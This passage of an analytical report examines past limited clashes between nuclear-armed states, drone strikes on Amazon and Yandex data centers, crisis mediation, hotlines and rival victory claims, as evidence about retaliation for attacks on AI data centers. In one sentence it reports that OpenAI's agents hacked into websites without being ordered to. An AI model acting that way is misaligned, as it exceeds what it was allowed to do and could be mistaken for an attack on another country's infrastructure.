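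Seven months later, Ukraine destroyed about a dozen Russian aircraft with drones, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the next day, and Russia kept attacking Ukraine with conventional missiles and drones.

Meduza argues that the doctrine did not clearly apply, because the attack did not disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons or threaten "the very existence of the state". The second test comes from the older doctrine. Since 2024, a conventional attack need only pose a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, but it would still be hard to argue that Spiderweb did. The drones also took off inside Russia, so they never flew across the border.

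Meduza's stronger point is that the doctrine doesn't oblige Russian leaders to do anything. Meduza also suggests that the SBU wanted to show that Russia's nuclear threats were bluffs. The attacks did show that Russia would accept more damage to its nuclear forces than its published policy implied. But because the doctrine leaves the decision to the Russian president, a future attacker can learn fairly little from his restraint in 2024 and 2025 about what he would do after a more damaging strike.

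### Iranian missiles over Israel

Almost all specialists believe Israel has nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this. In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time, with more than 300 drones and missiles, after an Israeli air strike killed Iranian generals in Damascus. Israel and its partners intercepted nearly all of them. In October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, and some hit Nevatim air base, where Israel keeps F-35 fighters. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and commanders, starting a 12-day war in which Iran fired hundreds more missiles, some of which hit Israeli cities. Iran attacked Israel again in 2026, in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes.

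Israel answered Iran's 2024 attacks with conventional strikes and fought the June 2025 war with Iran without using nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear state can therefore fire ballistic missiles at a nuclear-armed one several times without provoking a nuclear response. However, Israeli air defenses kept the damage low, and Iran never destroyed anything that Israel needed to survive.

### What these attacks reveal about restraint

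Ukraine and Iran provide better evidence than clashes between nuclear-armed states that governments can have reasons for nuclear restraint besides fear of nuclear retaliation. India and Pakistan may each have held back from using nuclear weapons because the other could retaliate with its own. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia must have had other reasons for not using them there, such as the likely reaction of foreign governments or the small military benefit of a nuclear strike. Similar reasons might restrain a government that had lost its data centers.

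But Russia had been at war with Ukraine for more than two years when the drones reached Armavir. It could respond by continuing its existing bombing, and its public already knew the country was at war. If a rival bombed a country's data centers in peacetime, that country's government would have to choose between doing very little and starting a war. The Iranian attacks on Israel are somewhat closer to this situation, because the two countries were not in open war in April 2024. But Iran was retaliating for a killing and did little damage.

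Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear that it was disabling their radars to clear the way for its own nuclear missiles. Acton worried that they would suspect the United States of being behind the strikes and preparing a nuclear attack. If the attacker itself had a large nuclear arsenal, the victim could fear a nuclear attack without suspecting a hidden sponsor. Although a non-nuclear attacker is easier to punish than a nuclear-armed one, its strike is also less frightening.

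### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

Early on 1 March 2026, a day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), quoted in an AP report in Fortune (2026), the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power. Water used to fight the fires did further damage.

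Amazon groups its data centers into availability zones, each with one or more sites, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. Banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services had outages. The American military runs an unclassified version of the Claude AI model on AWS but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

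Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain facilities again later in March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. A second zone failed in April, taking the whole Bahrain region offline. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed an attack on an Amazon building there. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* reports that Iran had warned days earlier that it could target American companies in the Gulf.

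Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery from the start. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, it said that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026)). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

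The American response to these attacks is hard to isolate because the United States was already bombing Iran. The bombing of data centers in Tehran two days later may have been retaliation in kind, but the timing alone doesn't show that. Iran had also given Washington more serious reasons to retaliate. IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage* describes Iranian attacks on American military bases across the region. The Amazon sites belonged to an American company but stood in the UAE and Bahrain, so the United States lost property without suffering an attack on its own territory, which makes these strikes very different from missiles landing in Virginia.

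### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex's data centers

Seven months after the Gulf attacks, Ukraine bombed AI data centers inside Russia, a nuclear-armed state. They belonged to Yandex, the country's leading internet company, which develops its AI models on three supercomputers. On the night of 7–8 October 2026, drones hit the company's site at Sasovo, which houses two of the three. The next night they hit Kaluga, its largest data center, and on 10–11 October they hit Vladimir, which houses the third supercomputer. Drones also attacked a data center of the Russian bank Sberbank, but a company representative said its operations had continued.

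Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), an article from the Russian science outlet T-invariant, reports that all three supercomputers were out of service. Four specialists told T-invariant that smoke may have done much of the damage. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, and soot in that air can settle on circuit boards and cause short circuits. The specialists thought cleaning could take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years, though none had inspected the equipment.

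According to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), the data centers Ukraine struck held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. By 10 November, Yandex had restored access to about 97 percent of the affected cloud data and had permanently lost the rest. The newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months.

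Ukraine struck Russian data centers to disrupt military planning and communications, according to a Politico report summarized in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*. Stopping Russian AI does not seem to have been the main aim. The intended target at Sasovo is also uncertain, because the data center shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that supplies the defense industry, as The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reports.

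The attacks also affected people with no connection to AI or the military. The Sasovo strike disrupted the websites of Russian Railways and several news organizations. The Vladimir strike interrupted more than 80 services, and damage to nearby substations left parts of the city without electricity. An attacker would have had great difficulty hitting only AI training at these sites.

President Vladimir Putin responded on 15 October that Russia was already retaliating, including against data centers, and blamed Ukraine: "They started it," according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026). But Reuters had found that Russia spent the previous month attacking Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Ukraine's president,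 Volodymyr Zelensky, said that his country was responding "in mirror-like fashion". Each government thus presented its own attacks as retaliation for the other's.

### Damage, delay and the value of the target

The attacks in the Gulf and Russia leave little doubt that drones can put a data center out of action. The attacker does not need to destroy every chip, because fire, smoke, water and power loss can also stop the machines. By the worst estimates for Yandex and Amazon, the damage lasts at least six months, the delay that Delaney requires of a successful strike.

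However, a strike can delay an AI program for less time than the repairs take. Amazon's customers moved their workloads to other regions, and an AI company could move a training run if it had enough spare chips elsewhere. Yandex was more vulnerable than an American company would be, because sanctions make it hard for Russia to replace equipment. Governments can also learn from the first attacks. The UAE is considering underground and blast-resistant buildings and a more dispersed layout for a major AI data center project, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

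The attacks are much weaker evidence about how a leading AI power would retaliate. Putin wants AI to revive Russia's economy, but Russia was never close to leading the field, so Ukraine's attacks could not deprive it of a chance at AI dominance. Iran damaged three commercial sites in the Gulf, which did not threaten America's lead. Neither Russia nor the United States has had to respond to the loss of a decisive lead in AI, which is the loss MAIM assumes.

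## Outside mediation and direct crisis channels

American officials have intervened in every major crisis between India and Pakistan since the two countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. If the fighting stayed limited because a much stronger country stepped in, these crises are a poor guide to a clash between the United States and China. No stronger country could restrain either of them, so they would have to stop the fighting themselves, using direct channels that have often failed.

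### Brokered bargaining

Most theories of nuclear deterrence date from the Cold War and consider only two rivals. In *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* (2018), Yusuf adds a third party and calls the result brokered bargaining. He tests this theory on Kargil, the 2001–02 standoff and the crisis after the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

In his model, India and Pakistan each act with two audiences in mind, the enemy and Washington. Each wants American support and fears losing it. Washington's main aim during the crisis is to prevent a nuclear war, whatever else it wants in the region. It can pass messages between leaders who refuse to speak to each other, and tell each side what it knows about the other's intentions. It can also offer aid or diplomatic backing, or threaten isolation. This leverage comes from the large gap in power between the third party and the two rivals, according to a review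 in South Asian Voices. A leader may also find it easier to give way to an American president than to the enemy.

The same arrangement can encourage risk-taking. If a government expects Washington to step in before a crisis escalates, it may start a fight it would otherwise avoid, or exaggerate the danger to bring the Americans in sooner. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to be less careful. It is especially dangerous with nuclear weapons, because the enemy may mistake a signal meant for Washington for real preparation for war. Yusuf and Zeb later found that most nuclear signalling in South Asia was noise meant for Washington, but this is reassuring only if the other side also recognizes it as noise.

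Yusuf builds on the political scientist Timothy Crawford's idea of pivotal deterrence, in which a third party keeps two rivals from fighting by leaving each unsure whom it would support. Stephen Cohen, an American specialist on South Asia, asked in a comment on Yusuf's book whether the model would still work if the United States moved closer to one side, as it has since done with India.

### Clinton and Sharif at Blair House

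Bruce Riedel was the only other person present for much of President Clinton's meeting with Nawaz Sharif on 4 July 1999. By his account, Sharif had phoned Clinton twice in the preceding two days to ask for help. Clinton had told him not to come unless he was ready to withdraw his troops, but Sharif came anyway. Riedel (2015) recalls in *Farewell, Sandy Berger, the Clinton Man Who Stopped Armageddon* that Berger, the national security adviser, told Clinton that morning that he had "one shot at stopping the spiral" and must persuade Sharif to pull back behind the old ceasefire line.

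Clinton used both a threat and a reward. According to Outlook India's *Excerpts*, an account of the meeting, he had a statement ready for the evening news that blamed Pakistan for the whole crisis. Sharif "went ashen" when he heard this. Sharif had also tried more than once to have Riedel sent out of the room, but Clinton kept Riedel there as a witness.

Sharif received little in exchange for withdrawing. Riedel later said that Sharif "wanted desperately" to find a way to withdraw "with some cover", Dawn reports. In a joint statement, Clinton gave him that cover by promising to take a personal interest in getting India and Pakistan to resume their talks, and Sharif agreed in return to restore the Line of Control. Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Vajpayee during a break to keep him informed, but India did not have to offer anything.

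American pressure probably shortened the war, but it did not decide who won, because Indian infantry was already winning on the heights. Clinton mattered more for giving Sharif a way to withdraw before India grew impatient enough to cross the Line of Control. The withdrawal badly hurt Sharif at home, where many Pakistanis thought he had surrendered in Washington what the army had won. Musharraf overthrew him that October. According to Dawn, Riedel had noticed confusion in Islamabad over who was in charge. A mediator can do little if the leader they persuade does not control the army.

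Kargil also gives some evidence of moral hazard. By Jilani's account, Pakistan counted partly on its nuclear weapons to bring in foreign governments. Those governments did step in, but the most important, the United States, sided with India. By refusing to reward the incursion, Clinton made another one less attractive.

### American and Gulf diplomacy in 2019

The United States backed India early in the 2019 crisis. After the Pulwama bombing, John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, told his Indian counterpart that Washington supported India's right to defend itself. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo later described the Balakot strike as a counterterrorism action. Bolton's statement may have made the strike easier to order, so a third party can encourage risk-taking by backing one side as well as by promising to rescue both.

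American officials became much more cautious once Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot and India was threatening to fire missiles. Bolton and Pompeo spent the night of 27–28 February on the telephone. The next day, Trump told reporters in Hanoi to expect "reasonably attractive news", several hours before Imran Khan announced that he would release the pilot. The timing suggests that Washington knew of the decision in advance, but not that Washington caused it.

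Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had more direct leverage over Pakistan, because both had lent it money in the months before to prevent a currency crisis. Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Mohammed bin Zayed, called both prime ministers. Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince had visited both countries that month, sent a minister to Islamabad and later to Delhi.

Pakistan had its own reasons to return the pilot, since holding him would have invited another Indian attack. The outside calls still helped that night, because Khan could not get through to Narendra Modi, while both sides kept talking to the Americans. If Pompeo is even partly right, the Americans also calmed each side's fear of a nuclear attack.

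### The dispute over who ended the fighting in 2025

On 8 May 2025, the second day of the fighting, Vice President JD Vance told Fox News that the conflict was "fundamentally none of our business". He called Modi the next day. According to CNN, Vance had seen alarming intelligence that reached Washington that morning, and he described to Modi a way out of the conflict that American officials believed Pakistan would accept. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and the Indian foreign minister, S. Jaishankar.

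Vance's call did not prevent the strikes on air bases a few hours later, which were the most dangerous attacks of the conflict. Trump announced the ceasefire on social media on 10 May, before either government did, and said that the United States had mediated it. He later claimed to have stopped the war by threatening to cut off trade.

India denies this. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that the head of Pakistan's military operations had called his Indian counterpart and that the two officers had agreed to stop fighting. In June Modi told Trump that there had been no mediation and no discussion of a trade deal in connection with the fighting. Pakistan thanked Trump and said it would nominate him for the Nobel Peace Prize.

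Both governments gave accounts that suited them, since India has insisted for decades that Kashmir is a matter for the two countries alone and Pakistan has long wanted outsiders involved. The accounts may still be compatible, because two officers could have settled the ceasefire by telephone after American officials had told each government that the other was ready to stop. Trump's claim that trade threats ended the war is much weaker, because India denies it and Pakistan had an obvious interest in flattering him.

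### Crises that ended without a mediator

Kosygin and Zhou negotiated for the Soviet Union and China without a mediator in 1969, and India turned down an offer of mediation after Galwan. The United States and Russia also dealt with each other directly over Khasham and the Black Sea drone collision.

Turkey's reconciliation with Russia is a partial exception. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, could not have punished either country, but he helped arrange the letter of condolence that ended the dispute over the bomber. A mediator without much power can therefore be useful when both sides already want to settle and need help with the wording.

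Nuclear-armed states have sometimes stopped fighting without an outside mediator. But the clashes that ended this way were easier to stop than those of 2019 and 2025. The fighting at Galwan and Khasham ended within hours, before lengthy diplomacy could begin, and the missile incident with the British plane needed no ceasefire. No two nuclear-armed states have bombed each other's territory for several days and then stopped without foreign governments urging them to.

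India might reply that the May 2025 crisis ended without mediation, since the two armies agreed on the ceasefire themselves. But each government knew that Washington was working for a ceasefire and could take that into account. Mediation clearly helped in South Asia, though it is unknown whether it was necessary in the faster crises. A planner who expects to do without it has no comparable case to rely on.

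### Who could mediate between Washington and Beijing

In Yusuf's account of regional powers, the mediator can coerce both sides because it is far stronger than either. No country is that much stronger than the United States and China. Singapore or Switzerland could carry messages, as Pakistan did between Washington and Beijing before Henry Kissinger's secret visit in 1971. But neither could threaten much or independently confirm that an attacker had no second wave of missiles ready. American officials mediating between India and Pakistan could at least offer them U.S. intelligence.

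Other governments have some leverage over one side. Japan could object to American forces using its bases for further attacks, and Washington would have to take the objection seriously, but Beijing would hardly accept a close American ally as neutral. Both governments respect Russia's nuclear arsenal, but Russia is China's partner, so Washington would distrust its assurances about Chinese intentions. The Gulf states and the European Union could threaten economic costs, but these would take weeks to have an effect, and a missile exchange could be over in a day.

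One could argue that the lack of a mediator would make both governments safer. If neither expects a third country to step in, each may think harder before it attacks, and neither has a reason to stage a nuclear alert to get that country's attention. This would help prevent a strike, but it would not help the victim's leaders find out afterward whether more missiles were coming.

### How the direct channels have performed

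American and Chinese officials have several ways to reach each other, including a telephone link between their defense ministries that they agreed to set up in 2008. But American officials have had difficulty getting China to use such channels in a crisis. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, American officials could not reach anyone in authority for hours. In August 2022, China suspended several kinds of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

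On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US government called it a spy balloon, while China said it was a civilian airship blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defense ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries' top diplomats met in Munich two weeks later, but their defense ministers did not hold another full conversation until April 2024.

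American officials want hotlines to be most reliable when relations are bad, while Chinese officials have tended to withhold contact until the other side behaves better. Some Western analysts add that Beijing fears a reliable hotline would make American forces bolder about operating near China's coast, another form of moral hazard.

The channels have worked at least once when a government feared an attack. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders were afraid the United States would attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned General Li Zuocheng to say that no attack was coming, and he called again in January 2021. Milley's message was easy to give because it was true and nobody had fired anything. An American official who called after bombing Chinese data centers would have to persuade Beijing that the attack was over. That official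 could not count on an answer, since China declined a call about a balloon that the United States had shot down without killing anyone.

### The AI-incident channel and dialogue

China and the United States discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and the Chinese commerce ministry called it their first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). An earlier official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had not led to a second round. On 25 September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where China wrote "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up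 separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says US and Chinese negotiators had been short of time and planned to take up specific problems in November. They would need to define what counts as a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also asked who would sit at each end of the line.

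The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the problem the channel might solve. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked into websites without anyone ordering them to. If American agents did this to sensitive Chinese infrastructure, LaRoche wrote, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that China was not under attack. A working channel could stop such an accident from looking like the start of a sabotage campaign, which is valuable under MAIM because governments expect sabotage. The caller would still need evidence, because a government that had ordered the hack would also blame a rogue agent.

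Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two men had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appeared in no written statement. China's own summary called for human control of AI but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement would do little to restrain a bounded strike, since a president would presumably order one personally.

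The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September talks, according to the same report. Both men also run the trade negotiations, so they have access to their presidents, but they have no authority over missiles. A message about a strike would have to reach military commanders within minutes, so the separate work on military communications may matter more.

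The trade connection also makes the dialogue vulnerable to other disputes. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centers. Two weeks later, it warned American firms about the growing risks of doing business in China, and Beijing accused it of "smearing" the country, as WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, but a crisis line has to work even when leaders are on bad terms. China broke off military talks in 2022 over a politician's visit, and it could also stop answering the AI channel over export controls, long before any military strike.

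## How both sides claimed success and stopped

After the ceasefire of May 2025, India and Pakistan each told their citizens that they had won. A government that can claim victory has less reason to attack again. The same is true of a government that can persuade its public there was nothing to retaliate for, as Pakistan did in 2016 when it denied that Indian soldiers had raided across the Line of Control. In both cases, the fighting can stop without either side openly giving in.

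A government can maintain a claim of success more easily when outsiders can't quickly check the damage, when the dead belonged to a force it can disown, or when it controls the press. A vague aim also helps, because nobody can prove that a government has failed to "restore deterrence" or "teach a lesson".

### The claims from Kargil to May 2025

At Kargil, Pakistan said that Kashmiri fighters held the heights and that its own soldiers were not involved. This gave Nawaz Sharif a way to retreat, because he could call on the fighters to leave without admitting that his army had lost. India had recaptured the important peaks and could claim victory whatever Pakistan said. But people in Pakistan who had heard that the fighters were holding out saw no reason to call them back. The denial also kept the army from openly honoring its dead, and it did not list 453 men killed in the fighting on its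 website until 2010.

After Balakot, India said it had killed a large number of militants and Pakistan said the bombs had hit trees. Both accounts reduced the pressure to fight on, since Indian voters had their revenge and Pakistanis had no deaths to avenge. South Asian Voices points out that the two governments also based their claims of victory on different events. India celebrated the strike, while Pakistan celebrated capturing an Indian pilot and sending him home.

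China said nothing about its own dead at Galwan for eight months, so the Chinese public had no death toll to be angry about, and Indians could believe that China had lost more men. After Beijing published a figure, a Chinese court in 2021 jailed a blogger who had questioned it for eight months. India could not hide its 20 dead, but Narendra Modi told opposition leaders four days after the clash that nobody had entered Indian territory, which, if true, meant India had no land to win back. His statement was hard to reconcile with his own officials' account of the fight, and his office had to explain it the next day.

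Russia's account of Khasham was the simplest. By disowning the dead contractors, it could say that the Russian state had suffered no attack.

In May 2025 the order of events let both governments claim success. Pakistan shot down Indian jets on the first night, so it could say that it had restored deterrence then. India hit Pakistani air bases on the last night and could say that the "force of Indian arms" had made Pakistan stop. South Asian Voices warns that a future crisis may not give each side its own success.

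The claims then grew. The number of Indian jets Pakistan said it had shot down rose from five on the first day to seven a year later. An opinion article in The Express Tribune said Pakistan had destroyed two Indian S-400 air defense batteries and that the crisis had cost India about 7.5 times as much as Pakistan. At the first anniversary, according to Al Jazeera's *Two wins, two losses*, Pakistan claimed to have beaten an enemy "five times larger than itself" using a tenth of its military potential.

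### Whether the public believed them

Most Pakistanis seem to have accepted their government's account in 2025. *India and Pakistan both claim victory* (Chance, 2025) describes a conflict without winners, but it shows party activists marching under fireworks in the Pakistani city of Larkana the day after the ceasefire. Gallup Pakistan polled more than 750 people between 12 and 18 May and found that 96 percent thought Pakistan had won. The Standard's *Majority of Pakistanis Believe Ceasefire Was Good Decision* reports that 91 percent of them approved of the ceasefire. That month the ruling party won a by-election in Sialkot, a border district, with 59 percent of the vote, up from 41 percent in 2024, according to The Diplomat's *Military's Popularity Surge Reshapes Pakistan's Political Landscape After India Clashes* (2025). A single by-election is weak evidence, since ruling parties have other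 advantages in such contests, but the result fits the poll.

Indian opinion is harder to judge. Modi's party increased its majority in the election that followed Balakot, so voters did not punish him for a strike that had probably missed, although they were also voting on many other issues. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) includes no results on who won in 2025, but it suggests that believing in victory did not make either public friendlier. In spring 2026, 78 percent of Indians had an unfavorable view of Pakistan, up from 68 percent a year earlier, and 91 percent of Pakistanis had an unfavorable view of India.

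It is less certain that these stories ended the fighting. South Asian Voices argues that they made de-escalation politically possible. BASIC, which interviewed Indian and Pakistani experts, agrees that the stories let both governments stop without seeming to back down, but finds no evidence that they were decisive. The Gallup poll was taken after the ceasefire, so it cannot settle the question. Pakistanis may have approved of stopping because they thought they had won, or they may have been relieved and ready to accept any flattering account. At Kargil, Sharif withdrew even though much of the Pakistani public rejected his explanation. A story the public believes may therefore do more to keep a leader in power after a retreat than to make the retreat possible.

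### Soviet pilots over Korea

In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that rivals sometimes go further and help hide each other's attacks. His best example is the air war over Korea, where Soviet airmen fought Americans from late 1950 until spring 1953 in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. The Soviet Union sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft guns, and according to Soviet records they shot down 1,097 aircraft.

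The Soviet Union had tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, so this was combat between two nuclear-armed states 18 years before Zhenbao. The battles of 1969 were only the first that both governments admitted. American intelligence soon detected the Soviet pilots, but Washington kept quiet. The story came out in the early 1990s through Soviet archives and interviews with the pilots, according to Arbitter (2020) in *Book Review*. The United States released its own intelligence documents on the subject about half a century after the war, according to Lawfare.

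Carson gives two reasons for the American silence. First, if Americans had known that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, many would have demanded attacks on the Soviet Union, and the president might have found it hard to refuse. Second, silence showed Moscow that Washington still wanted to keep the war limited. In an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), he explains that a government that exposes its rival's secret operation suggests that it no longer cares about limiting the war. He compares limited war to a theater in which the two enemies can see what happens backstage but the public cannot.

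The theory also helps explain Khasham. The American commander declined to say who was in the force he had bombed, which made it easier for Moscow to disown the dead. When Mike Pompeo broke this silence in the Senate two months later, Moscow stuck to its account. Carson calls such a case an open secret. He thinks denial can still be useful after everyone knows the truth, because a government that won't acknowledge a fight is showing that it doesn't want a bigger one.

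Three political scientists assess Carson's argument in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020). John Schuessler notes that the theory accounts for 12 of the 16 foreign interventions Carson studied, in four wars. But he thinks it works because the great powers could tolerate losing those wars, and he would not expect it to hold in a war over Taiwan. Dan Reiter adds that an operation must be fairly small to stay covert. China needed an army too large to hide to drive the Americans back in Korea. Jessica Weeks doubts that democratic leaders can easily keep such secrets. A president who says nothing about an attack may look weak, and he will also look dishonest if the truth leaks.

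Carson's theory is about long covert campaigns in wars that could escalate. He excludes isolated raids and peacetime covert action, so the theory does not directly cover a one-night strike on data centers. He also warns that collusion creates moral hazard, because a government that expects its rival to keep quiet may attack more often.

### What a claimed victory does to the next crisis

Rival victory claims may also make the next crisis worse. BASIC's interviewees described "commitment traps", in which leaders who have boasted of one success feel obliged to match or exceed it next time. BASIC also found a widespread belief in India that Pakistan stopped because India was more willing to escalate. Pakistani experts fear that India now wants escalation dominance, the ability to do more damage than the enemy at every level of a conflict. If Pakistan's leaders share this fear, they may begin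 the next crisis with a heavier attack.

Commentators with different sympathies give similar warnings. Dawn's *After the crisis*, a Pakistani article that presents the conflict as a failure for India, says the two countries drew conflicting lessons, which increases the risk of miscalculation. The defense site 19FortyFive expects less caution next time because both sides seem to think they won. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* warns that the two militaries have set new precedents for which targets they may hit, and that Pakistan's in particular is making information operations central to its planning.

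The record since 2016 fits these warnings, as India went from a raid to an air strike and then to missile attacks on air bases. But new weapons could explain much of this. A government may also know privately that its claims are false. Both militaries are trying to fix what went wrong in May 2025, which they would hardly do if they believed everything they had told the public. India's boasts also did not force it to strike after the Delhi car explosion of November 2025. The greater danger is probably that India's leaders sincerely believe escalation worked. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) urges India to give up its policy of answering every terrorist attack with strikes.

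### Whether anyone could explain away a strike on a data center

The owner of a bombed data center would find it hard to keep the attack quiet, because many businesses would need to know whether to move their data. After the Iranian drone attacks of 1 March 2026, Amazon first said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of its sites in the United Arab Emirates. The next day, it said on its public status page that drone strikes were to blame, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). At least 25 Amazon services were still down, and at least 34 more were running poorly.

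Damage to a data center that only trains AI models would be easier to conceal with a cover story, because stopping a training run doesn't interrupt services such as banking. But the center's staff, suppliers and neighbors would still know about an explosion. If the owner were a listed company, its shareholders would expect to be told if it lost a site worth billions of dollars, and a sudden fall in the share price would alert everyone else. A government can order a company to say nothing, and China could probably enforce such an order for longer than the United States.

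Commercial satellites would make the damage hard to deny, as they did at Balakot, although governments can restrict the images. On 4 April 2026 the American company Planet Labs said it would indefinitely withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone. Shakil (2026) reports that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold such pictures. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that news organizations said this could seriously hamper their work. But the US government has no authority over Chinese or European satellites, and the same article includes a picture from the European Union's Copernicus program that shows smoke over a port on the Gulf of Oman.

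Even an open attack can leave room for rival accounts. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to Iran's Fars news agency, Iran hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. That aim is so vague that Iran could call almost any result a success. Amazon declined to comment on the claim, and Tom's Hardware cites an American defense contractor who said the government keeps its classified work in data centers inside the United States. Iran could therefore claim to have hit the American war effort, while the United States could say it had lost nothing important. These accounts did not end the war, but they show that a strike on a data center does not by itself force the victim to admit a serious defeat.

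Both sides can back down more easily after sabotage than after bombing. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, notes that an attacker can shut down a data center by disabling some of its cooling units. A cooling failure could pass for an accident, as could a fire. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 public systems without any attack. A government that discovered sabotage could avoid public demands for revenge by announcing an equipment fault, much as Washington kept quiet about the Soviet pilots. That explanation would become less believable with each additional site that failed. The saboteur might also treat the silence as permission to continue, which is the moral hazard Carson describes.

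After an open missile strike, the victim could instead say that it had lost little because a backup site was undamaged and its AI work was continuing. This might calm the public, as Pakistan's report of bombed trees did in 2019. But an attacker trying to stop the victim's AI program would need to know that the program had stopped. If the attacker believed the victim's statement, it would have a reason to bomb the backup site too.

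## What can be inferred from clashes that stayed limited

No clash between nuclear-armed states has led to nuclear use. But there have been so few clashes that the risk per clash could be very small or fairly large. Governments also chose which clashes to start, so the ones that happened were probably safer than the ones they avoided.

### The arithmetic of six quiet outcomes

Suppose every clash carries the same risk p of nuclear use and the clashes do not affect one another. The chance that n clashes all end without nuclear use is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the risk per clash, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

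| Clashes without nuclear use | 95% upper bound on the risk per clash |
|---|---|
| 6 | About 39% |
| 20 | About 14% |
| 60 | About 5% |

There have been roughly six clashes since 1969, depending on how many of the incidents involving Russia are counted, and none led to nuclear war. If the risk was the same and independent each time, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on it is 39 percent per clash. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but the belief that it is much lower needs support beyond the number of clashes that stayed limited. Even 60 such clashes would be consistent with a 5 percent risk each time, which is a very high chance of nuclear war for a government to accept.

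The record is also weak evidence for choosing between two more plausible figures, a risk of 2 percent per clash and a risk of 10 percent. The probability that six clashes all end quietly is 89 percent at the lower risk and 53 percent at the higher. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should now favor the lower one by odds of only about five to three.

These calculations are generous because the clashes were not independent. India and Pakistan fought three of the six, and each government learned from the previous crisis. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a paper from the Nautilus Institute, describes how India intensified its attacks in 2016, 2019 and 2025. If the risk rose too, the average over past crises understates the risk of the next one. Adding dozens of border scuffles and airspace violations would enlarge the sample, but a scuffle that ends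 quietly is poor evidence that a missile attack would stay limited.

### How leaders choose their clashes

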